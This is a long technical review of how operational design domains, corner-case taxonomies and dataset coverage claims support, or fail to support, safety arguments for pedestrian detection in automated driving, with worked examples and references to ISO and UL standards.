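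Six experts tried the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points in images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant, 552 inapplicable and 106 impossible to decide from existing test data. They then searched three public datasets for the 289 relevant hazards. They found 76, about a quarter, in the German driving dataset KITTI, and 34 and 57 in the two indoor datasets.

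The experts also outlined the parts of the images where they saw a hazard, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on the images. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rates as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the result. The KITTI figures are less reliable because the reference distances come from a laser scanner, which has trouble with some of the same surfaces, such as reflective or very dark ones. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel (2017) repeated the exercise with nine algorithms and again found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

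These results show that experts can identify places where stereo matching fails. Stereo matching is a favourable case, since anyone who knows how it works can predict that it will struggle with a blank wall. The designers of a trained pedestrian detector have less to reason from because they did not write the rules it uses.

### Corner cases by level

Other lists classify corner cases, which are unexpected situations that a perception system may not handle. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) extends a 2020 scheme that orders corner cases by how hard they should be to detect, from the pixel level upwards. Its examples are detailed enough for a film crew to stage.

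| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of the image | Dead pixels, blinding headlights |
| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | Snow, a first trip to the countryside |
| Object | A kind of object the network has not met | A bear, a person with a wheeled walker |
| Scene | The place or number of known objects | A fallen tree, a demonstration |
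| Scenario | Events over several images | A person stepping out from behind a trailer |

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker et al., 2021) extends the scheme to lidar and radar. Its lidar examples include a broken mirror inside the sensor and black cars that disappear from the point cloud.

Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, turned these levels into an ontology, a vocabulary of classes and relations that software can process. It has 100 classes, and a program converts scenarios written with it into files that the CARLA simulator can run. To add an unusual object to a scene, a designer links an entry to a 3D model. The model file determines how the object looks, so a coat's pattern would affect the simulated image without being part of the vocabulary.

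Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such schemes depend on examples that people find difficult and ignore what the training data contain. They point out that one earlier scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. By their definition, a new sensor reading x with label y is a corner case if and only if

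P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the labelled training data. The person with the wheeled walker is then a corner case for one network but not for another that learned from many such people. A developer can resolve a corner case by adding examples of it to the training set.

Taken literally, the formula would apply to almost any new photograph, because every particular image is extremely improbable. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate how close an image's features are to those of the training images. This measures unfamiliarity, as novelty detectors do, and unfamiliarity only roughly predicts failure.

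### Descriptions of pedestrians

Pedestrians have received the most detailed object-level descriptions. In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* (2022), Herrmann, Witt and colleagues start from the idea that a safety strategy needs a detailed description of a network's input domain. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, the ontology in this paper has 22 parts, and Herrmann's team demonstrated it on pedestrian detection, including partly hidden pedestrians. The team did not publish the ontology itself, so outsiders cannot check how finely it describes clothing or posture.

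Such descriptions take much less work to produce for simulated data, because the program that draws a pedestrian already stores the facts about that pedestrian. *SynPeDS* (2022), a set of simulated street scenes, includes much of this information and, for some images, pose and outlines of body parts.

For real photographs, people have to supply at least some of the facts. The posture study in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* started with 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities whose dataset entries already listed 17 body points, such as knees and elbows. The researchers used these points to compute whether each person's legs were together (38.9%) and whether they stood side-on to the camera (31.3%). They included only people taller than 60 pixels. With the camera from the side-street example, that limit would exclude adults more than about 50 metres away.

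### An object and its surroundings

A detector may recognise people in front of buildings but miss them in front of a park. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, argue that ordinary tests overlook such relations between an object and its surroundings. Benchmarks average over a whole object class, while scenario-based tests mostly vary speeds, positions and distances.

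They compiled their list from the psychology of human vision. Seven disorders of object recognition in people gave them seven possible failures of a network, such as recognising people from the front but not from the side, or failing to infer a person from one visible arm. To trace the causes, they describe a scene at seven degrees of detail:

- the general domain, such as a city
- the scene, such as a park
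- a group of similar objects
- a single object
- the side of the object that faces the camera
- a component, such as a hand
- the patterns and lettering on its surface

A tester links one entry from each level of detail into a chain and records whether the network recognised the object, misclassified it, missed it or detected an object that was not there. Comparing chains can show that a network recognises a kind of object in one setting but not in another.

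Padusinski and colleagues tried this by hand on three scenarios. In a test with a person crossing the road, a network repeatedly misclassified a 30 km/h road marking as a car and the vehicle stopped, so the test did not measure what it was meant to. A second network misclassified the stop-sign print on a T-shirt as a real sign. A third, trained on lidar scans of built-up streets in Karlsruhe, labelled a road through a flat meadow as vegetation at distances of five metres or more.

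The researchers chose these scenes to expose weaknesses, so the scenes cannot be used to estimate how common the failures are. The method also needs many more labels per object than an ordinary dataset. Padusinski and colleagues acknowledge that people could not label a large collection this way, and automatic labelling introduces its own errors.

### Defining the domain through data

Aviation engineers have included image properties in the operating domain from the start. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur alongside temperature and wind as environmental parameters for a system with an optical sensor. They also give each layer of the design its own ODD. In their example, a component for take-off must work from 1,300 feet below sea level upwards. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the network inside the component to altitudes from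 sea level upwards, and the rest of the component has to handle the lower altitudes.

Kaakai and colleagues also have a category for hidden factors. They call a data point a "novelty" if it lies inside the ODD by every listed parameter but would lie outside if the description included one more. They say novelties usually come from an insufficient description of the ODD. The category is useful after a failure, because engineers then know to look for a missing parameter. It does not help them recognise a novelty beforehand, since all the listed values are by definition inside the ODD.

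*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a formal link between an ODD and a perception dataset. Each scenario combines a model of the vehicle's motion, models of other moving objects and a description of the environment, such as a highway with at least 500 lux of light. A function then assigns every recorded data point to the scenarios it represents. Developers could use this to find scenarios with too few examples and to remove unneeded data. But two images in the same scenario may differ in a hidden factor, so a program could discard as redundant the only image of someone whose coat matches the wall. Rabe lists tests on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes as next steps.

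A risk assessment can also start from the neural network instead of the street, as Pavlitska and colleagues do with five general limitations: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. For lack of generalisation, the hazard is that the network misses an object in unseen conditions, and the safety goal is reliable detection in diverse and unseen scenarios. These cover every hidden factor without specifying any, so a test team still has to decide which scenes to record. Pavlitska and colleagues also distinguish limitations that come from poor data, which better data can often fix, from those inherent in the network's structure. A longer list of descriptors would mainly help with the limitations that come from poor data.

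### A patterned coat in front of a shop window

To compare the three levels of description, suppose a woman in a checked coat is about to step off the kerb at night, with a brightly lit shop window behind her. The values in the table are invented.

| Level | Descriptor | Value | What a designer can do in advance | Source if the detector misses her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Road type | Local street | Permit or exclude it | Map |
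| Scene | Illumination | Night, street lamps on | Permit or exclude it | Light sensor |
| Scene | Rainfall | None | Set a limit | Rain sensor |
| Object | Clothing | Coat with large checks | Include it in tests | Annotator |
| Object | Posture | Side-on, legs together | Include it in tests | Annotator |
| Object | Occlusion | Feet behind a planter | Include it in tests | Annotator |
| Object | Background | Window with mannequins | Include it in tests | Annotator |
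| Image | Pixels at maximum brightness | 6% | Set a limit | Image software |
| Image | Average brightness | 41 out of 255 | Set a limit | Image software |
| Image | Brightness of the coat and the window | 65 to 82, and 255 | Include it in tests | Annotator |

A designer can specify every row in the table in some way, but only the scene-level rows and the two whole-image measurements can serve as limits on where the car drives. The object-level rows describe details such as a pedestrian's checked coat, which a company can't control and the vehicle can record only after it has found the pedestrian.

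The vehicle can measure the average brightness and the share of pixels at the maximum without finding her, but it learns little about her from either. She takes up less than a thousandth of the image, so moving her two metres to the side, away from the window, would hardly change them.

Object-level and image-level descriptors also depend on each other. Suppose the street lamps put 10 lux on the coat, whose dark and light checks reflect 15% and 25% of the light. The window is about 600 times as bright as the dark checks and 400 times as bright as the light ones. If the camera sets its exposure so that the window just reaches the maximum pixel value of 255, and the gamma exponent is 0.45, the checks have values of 14 and 18 and the coat looks almost uniformly black. With an exposure 30 times as long, the checks have values of 65 and 82, so the pattern is visible, but the window becomes a white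 area without detail. "Checked coat" correctly describes the street in both cases, but the checks are visible in the network's input only in the second. Which image is harder for the network depends on whether it relies more on outlines or on surfaces.

The vehicle could do somewhat better by measuring parts of the image separately. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels divides into 144 squares of 120 by 120 pixels, and software could flag every square in which more than half the pixels are at the maximum value. If the 6% in the table form one block, they would cover about nine squares. The car could then slow down whenever a flagged square lies beside its path, without first having to detect a person there. On a shopping street at night, however, nearly every frame would trigger this slowdown.

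Annotators can fill in the remaining rows only for recorded images in which they can see the woman. In the darker picture they might miss her too, or label the coat "plain". They may also disagree about whether mannequins make a background "cluttered".

### Nineteen practitioners at five companies

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked people who build such systems how they use ODDs. They held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. ODDs came up in all seven, and 12 of the 19 discussed them.

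Several interviewees described two separate tasks for the vehicle: detecting that an ODD applies and detecting that it no longer does. For each, engineers must specify what the vehicle has to detect and how accurately. The researchers count both tasks among the open challenges.

The interviewees also use ODDs to organise data. One described sorting camera images by the ODD's categories to find gaps, then collecting more images of conditions where the network does badly, such as night or snow. The same person said that frames with animals in them are hard to find. Another interviewee asked how to ensure that the data cover a wide enough variety of children. "Child" is a single entry in a list, but children differ in size, clothing and movement.

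An engineer who works on image quality said that sharpness and similar properties can be measured objectively, but that their relation to a network's performance is "not at all linear". This is the main difficulty with image-level descriptors. A developer can write a limit on blur into an ODD, but needs experiments with the particular network to know where to set it. Annotation adds uncertainty. Interviewees suspected that annotators label people less accurately on rainy nights, and reported confusion over which lane a car is in during a lane change.

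The researchers recruited mostly through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, and the interviewees could not disclose their numerical targets. Practice may also have changed since 2022. The study is better evidence of which problems engineers run into than of how common those problems are.

### Whether longer lists predict failures

A longer list of descriptors is worth the extra work if it helps a developer predict which objects a network will miss. To test this, a developer could train one simple predictor on scene-level descriptors alone and another on scene-level, object-level and image-level descriptors, then compare them on images from a new city.

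Neither the CV-HAZOP paper nor the Iceberg paper includes such a comparison, and one is hard to find elsewhere, though it may exist. CV-HAZOP comes closest, but it compares marked areas with whole images and does not include weather or road type as competing predictors. *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023) proposes a way to measure how corner cases affect networks that label every pixel, a related but different question. The weak results of Salvi and colleagues' monitor do not settle the question, because its inputs described the scene and the whole image but no individual object.

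Some of the data for a test already exist. Heidecker, Susetzky and colleagues (2023), in *Context Information for Corner Case Detection in Highly Automated Driving*, added labels to the BDD driving images for time of day, wet or dry road and dirt on the windscreen. A test would still require labels for individual pedestrians.

As an invented example of what the test could reveal, suppose a detector misses 400 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 200 of those misses are among the 3,000 people recorded at night. If a developer uses the scene-level list to choose 500 people to check, the best choice is people recorded at night, and about 33 of them would be misses. Suppose an annotator has also marked the 500 people who are about as bright as their background. If the detector misses 160 of them, checking this group instead would find nearly five times as many misses. If it misses 40, the descriptor is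 hardly better than "night". At one minute per person, labelling all 10,000 would take about 170 hours, roughly a ninth of the time that annotators spent on the GESD benchmark.

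## What a coverage claim can support in a safety argument

Each descriptor that experts add to a list makes the list harder to cover with data. How much harder depends on what the developer counts, because people use "coverage" to mean different quantities.

### Values, pairs and full combinations

Suppose an ODD description has ten attributes with five values each. The simplest count is the share of the 50 values that appear somewhere in the data. A stricter one is the share of value pairs, such as light rain together with a T-junction. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attributes, and each choice gives 25 value pairs, so there are 1,125 in total. The strictest count requires an example in every attribute cell, where a cell is a combination of one value from each of the ten attributes.

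| Attributes, five values each | Single values | Value pairs | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1,125 | 9,765,625 |
| 15 | 75 | 2,625 | 30,517,578,125 |

Suppose an operating domain has ten attributes with five values each. Every image has one value for each attribute, so five well-chosen images can contain all 50 values, and fewer than fifty can contain all 1,125 pairs. A developer could truthfully report 100% pair coverage for a data set that is far too small to train or test a detector. Covering every full combination is usually impractical, because a million test images can cover at most about 10% of the combinations with ten attributes and 0.003% with fifteen. Excluding combinations that will never occur, such as snow at 35 °C, rarely makes full coverage practical.

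One example per cell would also prove very little. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of the pedestrians in a cell, a developer needs about 300 independent pedestrians without a single miss. Doing this for all 9.8 million cells would take about 2.9 billion pedestrians. In practice, developers have to merge cells or cover only single attribute values and pairs of values.

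The percentage also depends on the length of the attribute list. If a developer who has covered all 1,125 pairs adds five attributes that nobody has labelled yet, coverage drops to at most 43%, although the images are the same. Anyone judged by the percentage therefore has a reason to keep the list short. A coverage figure means little without the list, the minimum number of examples and the method of counting.

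### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) describes the standard's aim as shrinking the set of scenarios that are both hazardous and unknown. Hazardous scenarios that arise from hidden factors belong in that set, so the standard allows for them. A draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021), notes that a gap in the specification may be unknown at a given time. The introduction to the final version (ISO, 2022) names the optical properties of the windscreen and the mounting of a sensor as possibly relevant, and neither is a property of the road.

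The standard is much less definite about coverage. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that test methods must sufficiently cover the relevant scenario space, for both known and unknown scenarios. But Birkemeyer and colleagues found no metric in the standard for judging whether scenario coverage is complete. They also reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not produce what the standard requires. The table of contents of ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a companion standard on test scenarios, lists annexes on random testing for unknown critical scenarios and on the sufficiency of traffic data.

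For unknown scenarios, developers have to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion "with sufficient confidence", in the wording that *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes. Betschinske and colleagues work through ISO's example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance B between collisions. False braking must be no more frequent than one event per B kilometres. If such events follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of driving a distance τ without one, at exactly that rate, is

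exp(−τ / B)

This falls to 5% at τ = 3B. If B were 1 million km, the test cars would have to drive 3 million km without a false braking event.

A distance test like this needs no list of attributes, because every hidden factor on the test routes contributes to the count as often as it occurs there. The test does assume that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. However, one scene can cause several failures in the same fleet, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes, and the rate may differ in another town. The distances also become impractical when the acceptable rate of harm is very low, as it is at higher levels of automation. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the test driving and found that none could fully replace it.

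*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that developers can set such targets for harms, hazardous behaviours or triggering conditions. The choice matters for hidden factors because a target for a triggering condition requires someone to have named the condition, whereas a limit on collisions applies whatever caused them.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this framework to machine learning. According to its introduction, detailed requirements are not possible because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so the document gives principles for an assurance argument that each project has to build for itself. It has clauses on the life cycle of data sets, on refining the definition of the input space and on re-evaluating the argument while the vehicles are in use.

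*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers at the chip company Qualcomm would turn these principles into checks. A data set is incomplete if the ODD includes night driving and the data contain no night scenes. It lacks independence if neighbouring frames of one video end up in both the training and the test set, or if all the data come from the same streets. One sample requirement is at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all of them annotated. But 10,000 annotated images of one street would pass, so this check is only useful alongside others.

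UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. Developers must attach measurable indicators to its claims and track them after release. If the indicator for a claim about pedestrian detection exceeds its limit in service, the claim was wrong and the developer must address the problem. This tracking is the most direct provision for unlisted factors, because an indicator can exceed its limit before anyone knows why.

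ISO is revising both ISO 21448 and PAS 8800, but the 2022 and 2024 texts remain current for now. The second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, although it had abandoned two preliminary projects, 8800-1 and 8800-2.

### From covered data to safe perception

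None of these standards states that covered data make perception safe. A developer who wants to get from one to the other needs an argument along these lines:

1. The ODD description includes every condition in which the car will drive itself.
2. The data contain enough examples of each attribute value or combination.
3. The labels are correct, and the test data are independent of the training data.
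4. In each cell, the network's error rate on the test data is below a set limit.
5. **In each cell, the error rate on the road will be about the same as on the test data.**
6. The rest of the car can cope with errors at that rate.
7. Perception is therefore safe enough within the ODD.

A coverage figure is evidence for the second statement only. The fifth fails if errors within a cell depend on hidden factors that are more common on the road than in the test data, as in the invented town where the miss rate rose from 2% to 21% with every listed attribute unchanged. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* makes the related point that, for ISO 21448, developers need to know how the probability of a triggering condition depends on the scenario. Counting scenarios does not measure that dependence.

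The other statements can fail too. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists fourteen sources of weakness in perception networks, drawn from discussions among safety experts. They include an ODD that cannot be specified in full detail, poor labels, and leakage between training and test data. To limit leakage, the Cityscapes street dataset puts each city in only one of its subsets.

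Abrecht and colleagues also separate the distribution of conditions in the ODD from that of the sensor data, so covering the conditions supports a claim about the sensor data only if the cameras and their processing match.

Collecting data in order to fill cells can make the fifth statement less likely to hold. Suppose a cell for snowy residential streets at night is empty, and a team fills it with 5,000 pedestrian images from one evening in one town. The people wear similar coats and stand under the same street lamps. If the images come in groups of 100 per street, and the correlation between errors within a group is 0.2, statisticians divide the sample size by

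1 + (100 − 1) × 0.2 = 20.8

The 5,000 images are then worth about 240 independent ones, and even that figure applies only to this town on this evening.

Abrecht and colleagues suggest using the ODD to plan data collection, and recording in many real situations rather than on a test track so that the data also includes a random mix of details the ODD does not specify. By this reasoning, a thousand images from a hundred streets are more useful than five thousand from one evening, although both sets have the same coverage figure.

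### Errors by street, camera and software version

A developer who reports how errors vary within a cell can find signs of a hidden factor without knowing what the factor is. Suppose a cell has test data from 20 streets with 100 pedestrians each, and the detector misses 40 of the 2,000. If it misses two on every street, the 2% average describes every street well. If it misses one on each of 18 streets and 11 on each of the other two, something about those two streets is probably responsible, because a street with a 2% miss rate would have 11 or more misses by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

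Both versions of the cell have the same coverage and average. Reporting the worst street along with the average would take almost no extra work, as long as the developer has recorded where each image came from. But this method can find only factors that vary between the groups. If one camera recorded all 20 streets, the figures don't indicate how another camera would perform.

A coverage claim should name the sensors and the software version. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri measured how far ahead two simulated cars, one with only a camera and one with a camera and a lidar, could detect a vehicle. By day the range was 204.8 metres for both. At night, without any light source, it was 135.0 metres for the camera-only car and 193.4 metres for the car with a lidar. The UN regulation on automated lane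 keeping requires a range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h, so only the car with a lidar would satisfy it at night. A developer would therefore have to exclude the attribute value "night" from the camera-only car's ODD but could keep it in the other car's.

Naming the software version in a coverage claim matters because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, two networks can score equally well on their loss functions and still have entirely different weaknesses. Retesting on the stored images after a software update takes only computing time, but a new camera requires new images.

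### Failures seen only once

The failures that a developer has already seen contain some information about those still to come. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to use it during wartime codebreaking. If a sample has N observations, and N₁ of them belong to types that appear only once, then the probability that the next observation is of a new type is roughly

N₁ / N

In an invented example, a fleet drives one million km and engineers find 60 perception failures, which they sort into types.

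| How often the type occurred | Number of types | Number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| Three times or more | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 21 | 60 |

The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 12/60, or 20%. Failures of unseen types should occur about 12 times per million km, with a standard error of 4.5, so the developer should expect one or two in the next 100,000 km. The estimate works because types that have appeared only once are a guide to types rare enough not to have appeared yet. It needs no list of attributes and provides a figure that the coverage percentage cannot.

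The result depends on how the engineers sort failures. If they merge seven of the single cases into one type called "pedestrian hard to see", only five types with a single case remain, and the estimate falls to 8% even though the failures are the same. Counting each unexplained failure as its own type avoids this underestimate. The estimate also covers only failures that somebody noticed, on the same kind of roads and with the same software. It does not indicate how severe the new failures will be.

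### A second sensor and monitoring in service

A second sensor supports the fifth statement only to the extent that its misses are independent of the camera's, which the developer has to measure. Suppose the camera misses 2% and the lidar 5% of 100,000 labelled pedestrians. If the misses are independent, about 100 of these people should go undetected by both sensors. If the actual number is 400, some factor affects both sensors, and a safety argument that multiplies 2% by 5% understates the joint miss rate by a factor of four. The labels have to come from another source, such as a second vehicle's recording, because a person whom both sensors miss appears in neither object list.

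Monitoring in service can also detect a rise in an error rate before anyone knows the cause. A car cannot record a miss when it happens, but software can find some misses afterwards. If a car detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, software can trace the same person back through the stored frames to 40 metres and count how often the detector failed. At 30 km/h that stretch lasts three seconds, or 30 frames at ten frames a second. The company would then have miss rates for every street without paying anyone to label images. The count would still leave out the people the car never detected, who matter most.

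Abbaspour and colleagues recommend tracking immediately available signals, such as shifts in the network's features and confidence, and checking real performance later with labelled samples. Novelty detectors can help, although they have the weaknesses on near-distribution inputs described earlier. Monitoring is also necessary because the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detectors would classify electric scooter riders as pedestrians because the detectors' training data contain no electric scooters. Engineers then have to explain what the monitoring finds. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes adding a new triggering condition to a statistical model when the known conditions do not fit the data.

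Feedback of this kind works only after cars have been exposed to the hazard. Recalls are its slowest and most public form, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the first repair. A safety argument that relies on monitoring therefore has to include measures that limit harm in the meantime, such as starting with few cars at low speed.

### Confidence scores from attributes

Another proposal is to use the attributes while the car is driving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a method for an automated parking system that must avoid hitting pedestrians.

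1. Start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian whom an object hides.
2. Trace the events that could cause it in a fault tree, a diagram that links causes with "and" and "or".
3. Attach attributes to each event. For a failure to detect an object, these are weather, illumination, sun angle, the car's speed and the shape of the road.
4. Turn the tree into a Bayesian network, which computes how probable one thing is given others. Experts set the initial probabilities, and data can refine them.
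5. During driving, enter the current conditions and read off a confidence score.

This is better than a bare coverage percentage because it links each attribute to a hazard, which shows why the attribute is on the list, and because it gives an answer for the conditions at hand. But the attributes for detecting an object don't include the object's clothing, its background or the camera's settings.

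The method also includes the network's uncertainty, which it estimates by running the detector several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. If the software did this for every image, that part of the score could react to a coat that matches its background. But it would share the limits of other confidence measures, since the network can miss a person in every run.

The coverage metric used in the score is the share of samples that show relevant scenarios. If 600 of 10,000 images show pedestrians in fog, the value is 0.06. Deleting 5,000 clear-weather images would raise it to 0.12 without adding any foggy scenes. The 600 images could also all come from the same morning, so the number of separate foggy days and places would be a better input.

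### What a count can establish

Coverage is most informative when it is zero. If a data set contains no pedestrians in snow, a developer has no direct evidence about how the detector handles them, whatever its average score, and so has good reason to withhold any claim about that case. The presence of many such examples would be only weak support for a claim.

Counts also help a team decide where to drive next, as one engineer in the Swedish interviews described. Pair counts are useful here because they show rare combinations that counts of single values miss. A data set may contain many rain scenes and many night scenes but only three images of rain at night. With 1,125 pairs, a team can review the whole table and choose the pairs that matter most for safety.

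Finally, outsiders can check a count. An assessor who cannot judge a neural network can still draw 200 images labelled "fog" and see how many show fog. NHTSA requested counts like this from Tesla for examples of glare, fog and dust.

A developer could publish a more specific claim so that outsiders can check the errors as well as the coverage count. Instead of "the data cover 100% of attribute pairs", it might state that software version 12.3 with camera A missed 40 of 2,000 pedestrians at dusk on 20 dry local streets in two towns, with 1 to 11 misses per street. An assessor with the images, the labels and the software could reproduce every figure in that sentence.
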